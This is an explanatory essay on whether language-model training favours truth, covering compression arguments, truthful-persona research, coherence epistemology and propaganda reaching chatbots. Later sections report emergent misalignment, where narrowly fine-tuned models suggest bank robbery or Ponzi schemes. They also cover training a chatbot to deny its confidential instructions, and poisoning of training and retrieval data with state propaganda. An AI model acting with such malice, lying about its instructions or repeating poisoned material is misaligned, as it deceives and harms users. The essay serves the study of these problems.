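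### Language models as compressors

A program can use a language model's predictions to compress a text, storing each token in $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token. Tokens the model expected therefore take fewer bits. The size of the stored text in bits is the total cross-entropy loss in nats divided by 0.693, so training a model to predict better also trains it to compress better. This size covers only the text, while description length also includes the bits needed to state the rule, or the model, that makes the compression possible.

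*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) builds a theory of language models on this two-part description length. It makes the simplifying assumption that text combines syntax, which appears everywhere, with pieces of knowledge, most of which are rare. In this theory, as models and datasets grow, the models learn common syntactic patterns first and then progressively rarer knowledge, so they learn rare truths late. The theory also offers an explanation of why models invent facts.

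Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting; LLM Training as Lossy Compression*, argue that models keep only the information relevant to their training objective. They report that next-token training brings models close to the Information Bottleneck bound, a theoretical limit on how far a system can compress its input while keeping the information needed for prediction. How close a model comes to optimal compression also helps predict its scores on many benchmarks, even across model families. This link gives the compression view some support, but the training objective is to predict text, and a model that discarded a widespread myth would be worse at predicting the pages that repeat it.

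### The description-length argument

Krestnikov used description length to motivate his experiments on contradictory mathematics. Suppose, for illustration, that a training text contains 1,000 problems, each solved once correctly and once incorrectly, and that stating the correct rule takes 200 bits. Given the rule, the correct answers need no further bits. If each wrong answer is an independent choice among 12 possibilities, about the average in Krestnikov's main experiment, it takes $\log_2 12 \approx 3.58$ bits, and all 1,000 take about 3,585. If the wrong answers all follow one false rule of similar length, they take about 200 bits, the same as the correct ones.

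The advantage of a rule depends on how many cases it covers. The table gives the cost in bits for three sizes of text.

| Answers | 50 problems | 1,000 problems | 100,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, following one rule | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong, scattered over 12 options | 179 | 3,585 | 358,496 |
| Wrong, following one false rule | 200 | 200 | 200 |

With 50 problems, a list of the scattered errors is slightly shorter than a statement of the correct rule. From the 56th problem on, the rule is shorter, and the difference keeps growing. By this reasoning, a model should gain most from truths that apply to very many cases in the training text, such as those of arithmetic and grammar.

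However, these totals do not imply that the model will prefer the correct answer, because it also has to predict the pages with errors. If it cannot tell which pages those are, its loss is still lowest when it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5, so the shortest encoding of the text is the one whose probabilities match the answers' frequencies.

A small model can allow for errors in its predictions even if it has no room to memorise thousands of them separately. The fact that half of all answers are wrong is a short, regular pattern, and a model that has learned it will assign half its probability to errors without being able to predict which ones will occur.

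The model would give the correct answer a probability above 0.5 only if it underestimated how common errors are. This might happen if it learned the correct rule faster than the range of possible errors, and training stopped before it had fully learned the errors. Only experiments can show whether models learn this way. Krestnikov now treats compression only as a motivation for his work, because two experiments he built to measure its effect turned out to measure something else.

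### Kelly's claim that truth attracts

The popular version of the view is much stronger. In *AIs Want to Be Honest*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly proposes that language models have a general bias towards truth. He compares truth to an attractor, a state to which a system tends to return. He argues that a new finding in biology has to fit with physics and everything else already established in science, so true statements support one another. In his view, a model trained on all of this gives extra weight to facts that many other facts confirm, while a falsehood fits badly with the rest.

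Distances between cities show what is right about this view. The 4,950 distances between 100 cities can all be calculated from 200 numbers, the latitude and longitude of each city. A learner that worked out these coordinates could predict distances it had never seen, but it would have to memorise each randomly wrong distance separately. Many true statements are connected in this way because they describe the same world.

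A false map can compress just as well, though. Moving one of 100 cities changes 99 distances but only two coordinates, and all the distances remain consistent with one another. Only other text would reveal the error, such as a report of the city's weather or a list of its neighbours.

Kelly replies that a body of belief outside science can be consistent within its own framework, but fails because it doesn't fit with everything else. On his account, models are biased towards what is most coherent "at the broadest scale". That bias would work against the false map if the training text contained enough about the city and the model connected it all. Kelly offers no experiment on whether models make such connections.

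Kelly's evidence is mainly his own use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. He reports that it describes correct answers as more complete, coherent and satisfying. This is weak evidence about next-token training, because Claude has had a great deal of further training and its descriptions of its own workings may imitate the way people talk about theirs. Kelly also writes that the bias "was not inevitable" and took teams of engineers and philosophers a lot of work. If so, deliberate training may fully explain it.

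Kelly also says that a model leans towards whatever enough sources agree on, which is close to the frequency view. His main example, that London is the capital of England, cannot separate the two ideas because the fact is both very common and well connected to other facts. A better test would compare a true statement that few pages make but many imply with a false one that many pages repeat but nothing else supports. The model should favour the true statement if coherence matters in the way Kelly thinks, and the false one if the strict frequency view is right.

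### Truths that follow no pattern

Many truths, such as a stranger's birthday, can't be worked out from general principles. Storing one date out of 365 takes about 8.5 bits, so storing 1,000 birthdays takes about 8,500 bits, whether they are the true dates or wrong ones picked at random. Compressibility therefore gives the true dates no advantage. The most compressible claim about birthdays is that everyone was born on the same day, such as 1 January, and it is false for nearly everybody.

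This is why Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to make mistakes about birthdays that appear only once in its training text, even when the text contains no errors. Krestnikov cites an earlier result by Kalai and Vempala (2024) that calibrated language models must hallucinate at a rate set by the corpus. Since a model can only guess at facts like these birthdays, compression alone cannot produce a general tendency towards truth.

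Repetition makes even an arbitrary fact compressible, but in this case the compression view predicts nothing that the frequency view doesn't. If 20 pages give the same birthday, the first takes 8.5 bits to encode and the other 19 can refer back to it using almost none. Twenty unrelated wrong dates would take 170 bits. But a false date that 20 pages have copied from one another compresses just as well as a true one, so the compression argument amounts to counting how many pages agree.

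A better answer is that arbitrary facts are rarely completely isolated. A biography may mention someone's star sign, which cuts the possible birthdays from 365 to about 30 and saves around 3.6 bits. An age at death or a remark about a birthday party may narrow them further. The true date fits all of these clues, and a random wrong one probably doesn't. This could give the truth a small advantage for famous people, because there is plenty of text about them. There are few or no such clues for most people, or for telephone numbers, catalogue numbers and the exact results of old football matches.

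### Falsehoods that are simpler than the truth

A falsehood can also be simpler than the truth. Many people believe that every fourth year is a leap year. The actual rule excludes century years unless they are divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year, but 1900 was not and 2100 will not be. The popular rule is shorter and gives the right answer for every year from 1901 to 2099. If the training text discussed only those years, a learner that looked for the shortest description would learn the false rule and wrongly classify 2100 as a leap year.

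The standard reply is that description length includes the data as well as the rule. A false rule can be stated in few bits, but it makes some true statements improbable, and improbable statements take more bits to encode. Suppose that the clause about century years takes 20 bits to state, and that a model without it assigns only a 1% probability to a statement that 1900 had no 29 February. Each such statement then takes 6.6 bits to encode, so from the fourth one onwards, learning the full rule gives a shorter total description. A learner therefore gains less from ignoring exceptions that appear more often in the text.

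This answer works well for claims that people often check in ordinary writing, such as those about dates, sums and distances. It is weaker where few pages report the contrary evidence, or where believers have an explanation ready for each piece of it. A commenter on Kelly's essay described geocentrism, the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth, as highly coherent but wrong. Krestnikov writes that "models compress text, not reality", and if a model were trained only on medieval European books, most of the text about the heavens would fit geocentrism.

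A conspiracy theory may have a similar advantage if it explains a hundred unrelated events by one secret plot, when the events actually had a hundred different causes. The view that training favours coherent accounts, whether or not they are true, is mainly about how models treat organised falsehoods of this kind.

The model can learn both accounts, even when one is much simpler. The full leap-year rule and the popular one together take perhaps a few hundred bits to store, and the model can use clues in the text to predict which one a page will follow, as it would with the encyclopaedia and the forum.

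## The view that models learn a truthful persona

Joshi and colleagues propose that when a model has learned both a correct account and a popular false one, which one it produces depends on the kind of author it is imitating. They hypothesise that truthful sources on many subjects share features, such as a formal style, and that a model learns to treat these sources as one cluster, or persona. When a passage has these features, the model would then answer as those sources would, even on subjects that the passage's author never discussed.

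The truthful persona view is a claim about the training text as well as about models. If truthful authors had nothing in common apart from being right, a model could not recognise them as a group, and an author's accuracy on one subject would not help predict their accuracy on another.

### Language models as models of authors

Andreas (2022) had already argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that predicting text often requires a guess about its author. One of his examples is an author who believes that rutabagas are sentient. The belief is false and presumably rare, but once it appears in a text, a model must guess what else such a person would believe to predict the following sentences well.

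Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopaedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe a different set, and a third believe both, including the parts that contradict each other. Each article consists of ten statements that its single author believes. He generated 10,000 articles without author labels and trained a small language model on them.

Of the articles the model then wrote, 31% were consistent with the first type of author, 33% with the second, and 36% only with an author who believes everything. So the model usually wrote each article from one point of view, although the encyclopaedia as a whole was incoherent. It also produced the three types in nearly the same proportions as the training text, so it did not favour authors with coherent beliefs over incoherent ones.

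Andreas also used a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activity as its input, to identify the type of author. At the fifth token of an unseen article, the probe was 98% accurate. When he started the model from its average internal state on articles by the first type of author, it wrote like that type 89% of the time. He concludes that there is no reason to expect such a model as a whole to have beliefs, because the beliefs belong to whichever author it is imitating.

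Something similar happens with real text, at least for a property simpler than truthfulness. Andreas cites Radford and colleagues (2017), who trained a model on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. The activity of a single unit predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive or negative. Setting that unit's value made the model write favourable or unfavourable reviews.

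For truthfulness, Andreas cites GPT-3's results on TruthfulQA. The model scored about 38% with an ordinary prompt, 58% with one that attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and below 20% with one full of conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained facts about the test questions, so Andreas takes the differences as evidence that the model adjusts to the author's goals. However, the share of answers that were both true and informative hardly changed, so most of the improvement probably came from evasive replies, which avoid mistakes without answering the question.

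### From single authors to a truthful cluster

A model cannot separate truth from falsehood on every topic by imitating one author, because no author writes accurately about everything. A health agency may be reliable on vaccines but have published nothing on medieval history. Joshi and colleagues therefore add a second level to Andreas's account, in which personas generate authors and authors generate text. The BBC and *The New York Times* would belong to one persona because they share many beliefs and a style of writing, while InfoWars and a similar site called Before It's News would belong to another.

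They define truthful text as text consistent with facts on which most experts in the field agree, and untruthful text as plausible errors that people have published, such as conspiracy theories. This excludes errors that a model invents, so the hypothesis is about how a model chooses among claims that sources have made.

A model that had learned such clusters could answer by combining two predictions:

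$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_k p(k \mid x)\, p(y \mid k, x)$$

Here $x$ is the passage so far, $y$ is an answer and $k$ is a persona. The first factor is the probability that the passage comes from that persona, and the second is the probability that the persona's members would give that answer.

Suppose truthful sources answer disputed questions correctly 90% of the time, untruthful sources do so 20% of the time, and each group wrote half of the text. If the model has no evidence about the author, it should give the correct answer a probability of 0.55. If the passage already contains three correct statements on other disputed subjects, and each counts as independent evidence, the odds that a truthful source wrote it are $(0.9/0.2)^3$, or about 91 to 1. The probability of a correct answer then rises to 0.89. After three false statements, it falls to 0.20. The earlier statements can be unrelated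 to the question because they affect the prediction only as evidence about the author.

### Predicting truthfulness from the question

Joshi and colleagues looked for signs of this inference in Alpaca, a version of the LLaMA language model fine-tuned to follow instructions. They gave it the TruthfulQA questions and recorded its internal activity while it processed each one. An automatic judge labelled the answers as truthful or untruthful. The researchers trained linear probes on half of the questions to predict the label from activity that came before the answer, and tested them on the other half.

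Probes performed best at the network's 17th layer, with an F1 score of about 65%. F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. Probes did no better than guessing on the standard instruction that came before every question, but they improved as Alpaca processed more of the question. Probes that also had access to the finished answer did only slightly better, so most of what they could detect was present before Alpaca began its answer.

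The researchers suggest that the network represents the style of the question or a false assumption in it. Conspiracy sites are more likely to ask and answer "Why is the COVID vaccine so deadly?", while "Are COVID vaccines safe for humans?" could come from a health agency. On the persona view, the same model may answer the first question falsely and the second truthfully.

A probe might instead succeed because Alpaca is better at some topics than others. To check this, Joshi and colleagues tested the six largest categories separately, and probes beat guessing in all but one. Economics was much easier to predict than stereotypes, which they take as a hint that there may be several smaller truthful clusters instead of one. The check doesn't rule out the possibility that Alpaca has learned the answers to some questions within a topic and the probe detects this familiarity, which would give the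 same result without any persona.

### Training on unrelated truths

If a truthful persona controls a model's answers on many subjects, a small amount of training should be able to shift all of them. Joshi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Alpaca, training it further on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions, and then testing it on the remaining 164. The facts in the training questions should not help with the test questions. For example, learning that blood type has no influence on personality does not help a model work out that a single day's weather does not reflect the climate.

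They also fine-tuned copies on false answers to the same questions and on two ordinary question sets, TriviaQA and MS MARCO. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers. Its last column covers a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, from which the researchers had removed questions similar to those in TruthfulQA.

| Fine-tuning | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Other misconceptions, human judges |
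|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

Training on ordinary question sets did not produce the improvement, so the improvement did not come from practice at answering questions. This result also fits the persona view. Popular false answers to trivia questions are rare on the web, so truthful and untruthful sources would mostly give the same answers. A correct answer is therefore little evidence of which kind of source gave it, and training on thousands of them need not shift the model's persona.

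The shift also required few examples. Fine-tuning on a fifth of TruthfulQA worked as well as on four fifths, and 20 examples in the prompt, with no training, raised truthfulness substantially. When the researchers left a whole category, such as conspiracies or superstitions, out of the training data, the model improved on that category nearly as much as when they included it. It could not have done this if it had to learn each correct answer separately.

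The model could, however, have learned a habit that works on TruthfulQA, such as answering "no". Many of the questions contain a false assumption, and Joshi and colleagues note that "no" is often the right answer. The separate misconceptions are the best check on this. On those, true answers raised the score by only about 5 percentage points, well within the margin of error of more than 10 points on each figure, while false answers lowered it by more than 23 points. The evidence for generalisation beyond TruthfulQA is therefore much stronger for an untruthful persona than for a truthful one.

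Alpaca had also already been trained to follow instructions, which may have strengthened the features that the researchers attribute to next-token prediction. They therefore trained models from scratch.

### Truthful and untruthful sources of arithmetic

In this experiment, every line of training text names a source and gives an equation. The equations use invented operators, each with two possible readings. For example, one reading of an operator might add 3 and 2 to give 5, while the other subtracts 2 from 3 to give 1. The researchers picked one reading of each operator at random and called it true. A truthful source uses the true reading at least 80% of the time, and an untruthful one at most 20%.

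They built two worlds, each with three sources that use all four operators. In the first world, sources A and B are truthful on every operator and C is untruthful on every operator, so there is a truthful cluster. In the second, each source is truthful on only two operators, with little overlap:

| Operator | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true |
| 3 | false | true | false |
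| 4 | false | true | true |

Both worlds also contain four sources, D to G, that never use the fourth operator in the training text. D is untruthful on the first three operators, E is truthful on one of them, F on two and G on all three. Joshi and colleagues trained a small four-layer network on each world and asked it to complete equations in which D to G use the fourth operator.

In the world with a truthful cluster, the network tended to give the true reading for G and the false one for D. In the other world, it showed no consistent trend and tended to give the false reading for G. The researchers explain that G most resembles A, which is truthful on the first two operators but uses the false reading of the fourth.

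The frequency of true answers cannot explain the difference. In both worlds, two of the three sources that use the fourth operator are truthful about it, so on average about 63% of those equations have the true reading. A model that ignored the sources would have answered the same way in both worlds. The network relied on the sources that G resembled, which gave true answers only where truthful sources agreed with one another across subjects.

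In a related test with four sources and 8 to 20 operators, the researchers trained probes on half of the operators to predict whether the network would give the true reading, then tested them on the other half. The probes did better in worlds with a truthful cluster, where a feature learned from one operator could carry over to another.

To examine how the network reached its answers, the researchers also trained one probe to recover the true answer from the last layer, and another to recover the false one, just before the two answers diverged. For the untruthful source D, the probes recovered the true answer 93% of the time and the false one 96% of the time. For G, the figures were 100% and 79%. Control probes trained to recover the result of an unrelated operator succeeded between 24% and 48% of the time. The network apparently computed both answers and then selected the one that fit the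 source. If large models work the same way, this would explain why light fine-tuning changes their truthfulness so easily, since it would only have to change which answer they select.

### Choosing a source and learning the truth

In this arithmetic experiment, the training text would have been identical if the researchers had called the opposite readings true, so the network would have learned the same thing. They also designed the two readings to be about equally hard to compute. A network can evidently use a source's membership of a cluster, but it has no way to tell in this experiment which cluster is right. Joshi and colleagues leave open whether true answers are simpler to model in real text, which is the question the compression view is meant to answer.

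On the persona view, five truthful pages out of 100 could determine the model's answer after a passage in their style. This is still frequency matching given the context, as with the encyclopaedia and the forum. The view goes beyond frequency matching for combinations that the training text does not contain, such as G and the fourth operator. The model then has to take an answer from similar sources, which gives those sources an influence beyond their share of the text. But sources in the untruthful cluster gain influence in the same way, because the model uses them to fill in answers for other members of that cluster. If no truthful source has written about a subject, the hypothesis gives the model no truthful answer to select.

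The arithmetic experiment also makes the model's task easier than it would be on the web. Each equation starts with a token that names the source, whereas a real model has to infer the source from the text. The truthful sources also agree on nearly everything, unlike real ones. Nobody knows which features real models use to group truthful sources, and Joshi and colleagues say these features might be spurious. If the main cue is formal prose, for example, a model would give extra weight to a conspiracy theory written in that style. A model might also use a small number of claims labelled by fact-checking websites to group the rest.

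### Narrow training that changes a whole character

Research on harmful behaviour provides better evidence that large models group traits into characters. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The training data consisted of 6,000 programming requests answered with vulnerable code, and none of it mentioned wanting to harm people.

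Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, obtained the same effect with bad advice. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. After training on the incorrect car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice in the same fields did not have this effect.

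The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. They compared 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning and found ten that strongly controlled the harmful behaviour. The strongest, which they call the toxic persona feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary training text. Adding it to the activity of the original GPT-4o made its answers malicious, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made their answers less malicious. Several other features were associated with sarcasm.

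Wang and colleagues propose that the model learned such characters during next-token training. Fine-tuning on bad advice then made the characters more active because this lowered the loss on that advice, and the characters' other traits appeared too. The effect was easy to reverse. After further fine-tuning on about 120 examples of secure code, the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, although it had nothing to do with programming.

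These characters do not divide neatly into truthful and untruthful ones. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, whereas strengthening a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. Models trained on insecure code were also notably less likely to give incorrect answers than models trained on bad advice. A change in a model's moral behaviour is therefore poor evidence of a change in its truthfulness.

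Later work supports the claim that the characters come from the original training text. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening individual features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant part of the internal activity before any harmful fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning cannot have created it.

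*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports a result similar to that of the probes that predicted truthfulness from the question alone. Models' activity on the test questions, recorded before any narrow fine-tuning, partly predicted how well aligned their answers to those questions would be afterwards.

Fine-tuning might damage a model's ability to keep personas apart, as well as select a different persona. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises this possibility and proposes training a model on harmful data while holding its other personas steady, to see whether the assistant can become harmful without such a collapse.

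### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, extended these ideas to chatbots. In its account, next-token training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training refines one of them, called the Assistant. Each training example acts as evidence about the Assistant. The paper suggests predicting an example's effect by asking what sort of character would give that reply to that request.

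This explains why context can change the effect of the same reply. A programmer who inserts a security flaw without being asked may be malicious, but one who does so on request may only be following instructions. When the prompt asks for insecure code, training on that code does not produce broad misalignment. By the same reasoning, Marks and colleagues expect that training a chatbot to deny that it has confidential instructions will make it more willing to lie in general. They recommend training it to say that it cannot reveal them.

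In one of their examples, a model fine-tuned to use outdated names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states. Someone who used those names probably lived in the 19th century, when this was correct. The training examples contained nothing about states, but they shifted the model's answer towards the beliefs of a consistent character from that time. A persona can therefore affect a model's factual claims about new subjects, whether or not those claims are still true.

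Some false answers do not come from the persona. Marks and colleagues compare a model to a novelist whose character says that water boils at 50°C. The novelist may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the right temperature. Similarly, a model that imitates a knowledgeable assistant may still miscount the letters in a word because it lacks the ability to count them correctly. Selecting a truthful character helps only with facts that the model has learned.

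It is less clear what happens to those facts while a model plays a character who would deny them. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compares what a model says while playing a person with a historically different worldview to what it internally treats as true. The arithmetic experiments suggest that the two could differ, since the network computed the true answer even for its least truthful source. However, that network had only four layers, and its answers were single numbers.

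Making up facts may be a trait of its own. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of internal activity that control a model's character traits, and Marks and colleagues report that a tendency to hallucinate is one of these traits. But inventing a fact is different from repeating a popular myth, and Joshi and colleagues deliberately left invented facts out of their definition of untruthful text.

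Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour their account explains. They expect that much longer training after the next-token stage could teach models to pursue goals in ways unlike those of any character in the original text.

### Adding better characters to the training text

Most of these experiments alter a model that has already been trained. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, instead changed the original training text. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, about 1% of the text was added documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. Another model's text included a similar amount in which they behave badly. They then described situations to each model and had it choose between an aligned and a misaligned action for an AI assistant.

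Without extra documents, the model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding documents about well-behaved systems reduced this to 9%, while adding documents about badly behaved systems raised it to 51%. Removing most discussion of AI from the ordinary text, with no extra documents, lowered the rate from 45% to 31%.

Frequency could explain much of this, because the researchers had written thousands of documents about situations similar to each test question. They therefore also tested the model on 1,503 questions for which they had written no such documents. On these, the good examples still reduced misaligned choices from 40% to 6%, but the bad examples had no effect. The model had apparently learned something general about how AI assistants behave. The difference between good and bad examples does not necessarily reflect a preference for good ones. If the web already contains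 many stories about dangerous AI, adding more will change the overall portrayal of AI less than adding the same number of good examples.

The effect also persisted after all the models received the same training as assistants. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model without them.

These results don't measure truthfulness, because the questions are about what an assistant would do and have no factual answer. Tice and colleagues tested factual knowledge separately to check whether their method had done any harm. After the assistant training, the model with good examples throughout its training text scored 51% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and the model without them scored 53%, so a better-behaved character did not improve factual knowledge. But MMLU is a weak test of a truthful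 persona, because it was not built around questions that many people answer wrongly in the same way.

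## The view that training favours coherence and is indifferent to truth

According to the coherence view, language models' apparent preference for truth is really a preference for consistency, because neither compression nor personas depend on truth. If a false account is as orderly as the true one, models should learn it equally well.

A coherent falsehood follows one rule or story, so each part helps to predict the rest. When it is as common as the correct answer, the coherence view predicts that a model will split evenly between the two. When the errors are scattered, both the coherence view and the compression view predict that the correct answer will do better. Krestnikov's experiments with false mathematical rules mostly fit the coherence view, and he concludes that training in these settings provides no inherent "truth compass".

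### Orderly falsehoods

Anyone familiar with Western astrology can predict much of what an astrologer will write about a person born on 5 April. The sign is Aries, a fire sign ruled by Mars, and the person is supposedly bold and impatient. Thousands of books and websites make the same connections, whatever people born in early April are like. Horoscopes are less consistent, since two columnists may predict quite different fortunes for Aries on the same day. A model should therefore learn the doctrine well and the forecasts badly, although neither is true.

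Fiction shows the difference between consistency and truth more clearly, since nobody disputes that it is invented. Novels, films and fan sites agree that Sherlock Holmes lived at 221B Baker Street, so a model can learn this as easily as a real address. But Arthur Conan Doyle put Dr Watson's war wound in the shoulder in the first novel and in the leg in the second, so its position is harder to predict than the address, even though both details are equally fictional.

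A popular misconception is often a single claim that many people make in the same form. For example, people who wrongly believe that humans use only a fraction of their brains nearly always put it at 10%, so their errors agree. Lin and colleagues built TruthfulQA from shared mistakes of this kind, and Krestnikov describes his experiments with consistent false rules as a controlled version of what they observed.

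These examples make it plausible that models learn coherent falsehoods, but they don't show which answer a model gives when nothing in the context reveals the source. Astrology and fiction usually come with clear signs of what they are. A model can predict a horoscope after a heading about star signs and still describe Mars correctly in an article on astronomy. Falsehoods written as ordinary prose, as state propaganda often is, are a harder test because they lack such signs.

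### Coherent systems that contradict each other

Philosophers discussed a similar problem long before language models. According to the coherence theory of truth, a statement is true if it belongs to a coherent system of beliefs. Bertrand Russell objected that there can be more than one such system. In a 1907 essay, he argued that a coherent set of statements could include the claim that Bishop Stubbs, a respectable historian who died in his bed, was hanged for murder. In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Russell added that a sufficiently imaginative novelist could invent a past for the world that fitted everything people know but was quite different from the real past.

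Western astrologers usually measure the zodiac from the spring equinox, while most Indian astrologers measure it from the stars. The two starting points have drifted apart over the centuries, so a person born on 5 April is an Aries in the first system and a Pisces in the second. Both systems follow exact rules and have a large literature, so comparing their consistency would not show which one, if either, is right about the person.

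Laurence BonJour answered Russell's objection in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985). He defended coherence as a test of whether beliefs are justified, without claiming that truth consists in coherence. In his account, a system of beliefs about the world must also take in observations, which people do not choose. A novelist can write a consistent story, but a system of beliefs has to remain coherent as new observations arrive. If it does so for a long time, the best explanation is that it is roughly accurate. BonJour later gave up the coherence theory, but this reply remains the standard one.

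The reply applies only indirectly to language models. A model in next-token training has no observations of its own and is trained only on text by people who may have made some. Text that records observations, such as a ship's log or a weather report, can therefore act as an outside check on a false account of the world, but articles that merely repeat the account cannot, however many there are.

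### When agreement is evidence

C. I. Lewis gave the classic argument for trusting consistent reports in *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946). Suppose several unreliable witnesses separately tell the same detailed story. Each report may be weak evidence by itself, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if all the witnesses had made the same mistake, so their agreement can make the story very probable.

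The argument is easy to put into numbers. Two independent sources each give the right answer half the time and otherwise pick one of 10 wrong answers at random. They are both right with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. They are both wrong with the same answer with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025. They therefore agree 27.5% of the time, and an answer on which they agree is right with probability 0.25/0.275, or about 0.91. In general, if each source is right with probability $r$ and there are $n$ equally likely wrong answers,

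$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{r^2}{r^2 + (1-r)^2/n}$$

If the second source copies the first, they always agree, and the answer is right only half the time. The table gives a case in which no source copies another, and some cases in between.

| How the sources are related | Probability that an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|
| Independent, with mistakes spread evenly over 10 answers | 0.91 |
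| The second copies the first a tenth of the time | 0.79 |
| The second copies the first half the time | 0.59 |
| The second always copies the first | 0.50 |
| No copying, but all mistakes are the same | 0.50 |

Even occasional copying weakens the evidence considerably, because it accounts for most of the cases in which both sources are wrong. The last row describes a shared misconception, which can lead two people to the same wrong answer even if neither has read the other. A third independent source that agrees with the first two raises the probability from 0.91 to 0.99, whereas a million copies of one source leave it at 0.50.

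Erik Olsson has stressed that independent sources must also each have some credibility of their own for their agreement to count as evidence. If the sources guess at random among all 11 answers, each is right one time in 11, and the formula gives the same probability for an answer on which two of them agree.

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that more coherence does not always mean a higher probability of truth, even when sources are independent and partly reliable. They compared sets of reports that start out equally probable and come from equally reliable sources. Which set ends up more probable can depend on how reliable the sources are, so no ranking by coherence alone always orders the sets correctly. Olsson reached a similar result in *Against Coherence* (2005).

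Consistency is therefore evidence of truth only when the sources' errors are independent and the sources have some accuracy. Next-token training doesn't depend on whether either condition holds. Its loss counts ten copies of an article the same as ten separate investigations that reached the same result. Developers remove many duplicates, but far from all. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb, a public collection of web text for training models. FineWeb's developers had removed duplicates within each crawl of the web but not between crawls. Removing the duplicates between crawls as well would have left 58 million articles.

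### Propaganda that chatbots find by searching

A chatbot may repeat propaganda because the model learned it in training, or because the chatbot searched the web during the conversation and placed the pages it found in the model's context. In the second case, the answer is weak evidence of what next-token training favours, because the search does not change the model's parameters. Many reports on propaganda in chatbots do not separate the two cases.

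The most prominent case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites also known as Portal Kombat. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to an American Sunlight Project count cited in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The sites don't seem to be intended for human readers. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* notes that they have no search function and contain obvious mistranslations.

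In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published tests of ten chatbots. The tests used 15 false stories that the network had spread, The Decoder reported. NewsGuard found that the chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 33% of their answers, and took this as a sign that the network was "grooming" language models.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, disputes both the figure and the explanation. The researchers object that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts, used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and counted some answers that had flagged the claims as disinformation. In April 2025, they put 13 prompts to four chatbots, repeating each prompt from Manchester and Bern. Of the 416 answers, only 21 (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 cited a Pravda site.

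Almost all of these citations came in reply to narrow prompts about details that mainstream news had not covered. The researchers therefore attribute the citations to "data voids", subjects on which a search finds few reliable pages. This explains the citations well, but it doesn't rule out manipulation, since a propagandist can deliberately write about subjects that nobody else covers. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. The other 17 false answers may have drawn on other websites or on training, or may have had no source. The sample is small, and the researchers call their work preliminary.

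Demos, a British think tank, tested five models in 2026 on 50 stories from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. According to Lasi.lv's *Pētījums*, a Latvian report on the study, 16.6% of the answers used the organisation's material in ways that could spread its propaganda, while 52% rejected or refuted the claims. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that the information came from a sanctioned source. OpenAI replied that the model Demos tested was no longer in use and had been available only to developers.

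Demos also warned of "RAG poisoning", according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches documents for a model to use in its answer. A propagandist poisons this process by placing false stories on sites that look credible. Li and colleagues showed the influence of such documents by giving models state media articles when asking about territorial disputes. Even without training on the articles, the models' answers shifted towards the claims of the country that had published them, most strongly when the articles were in English.

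### Propaganda in the training text

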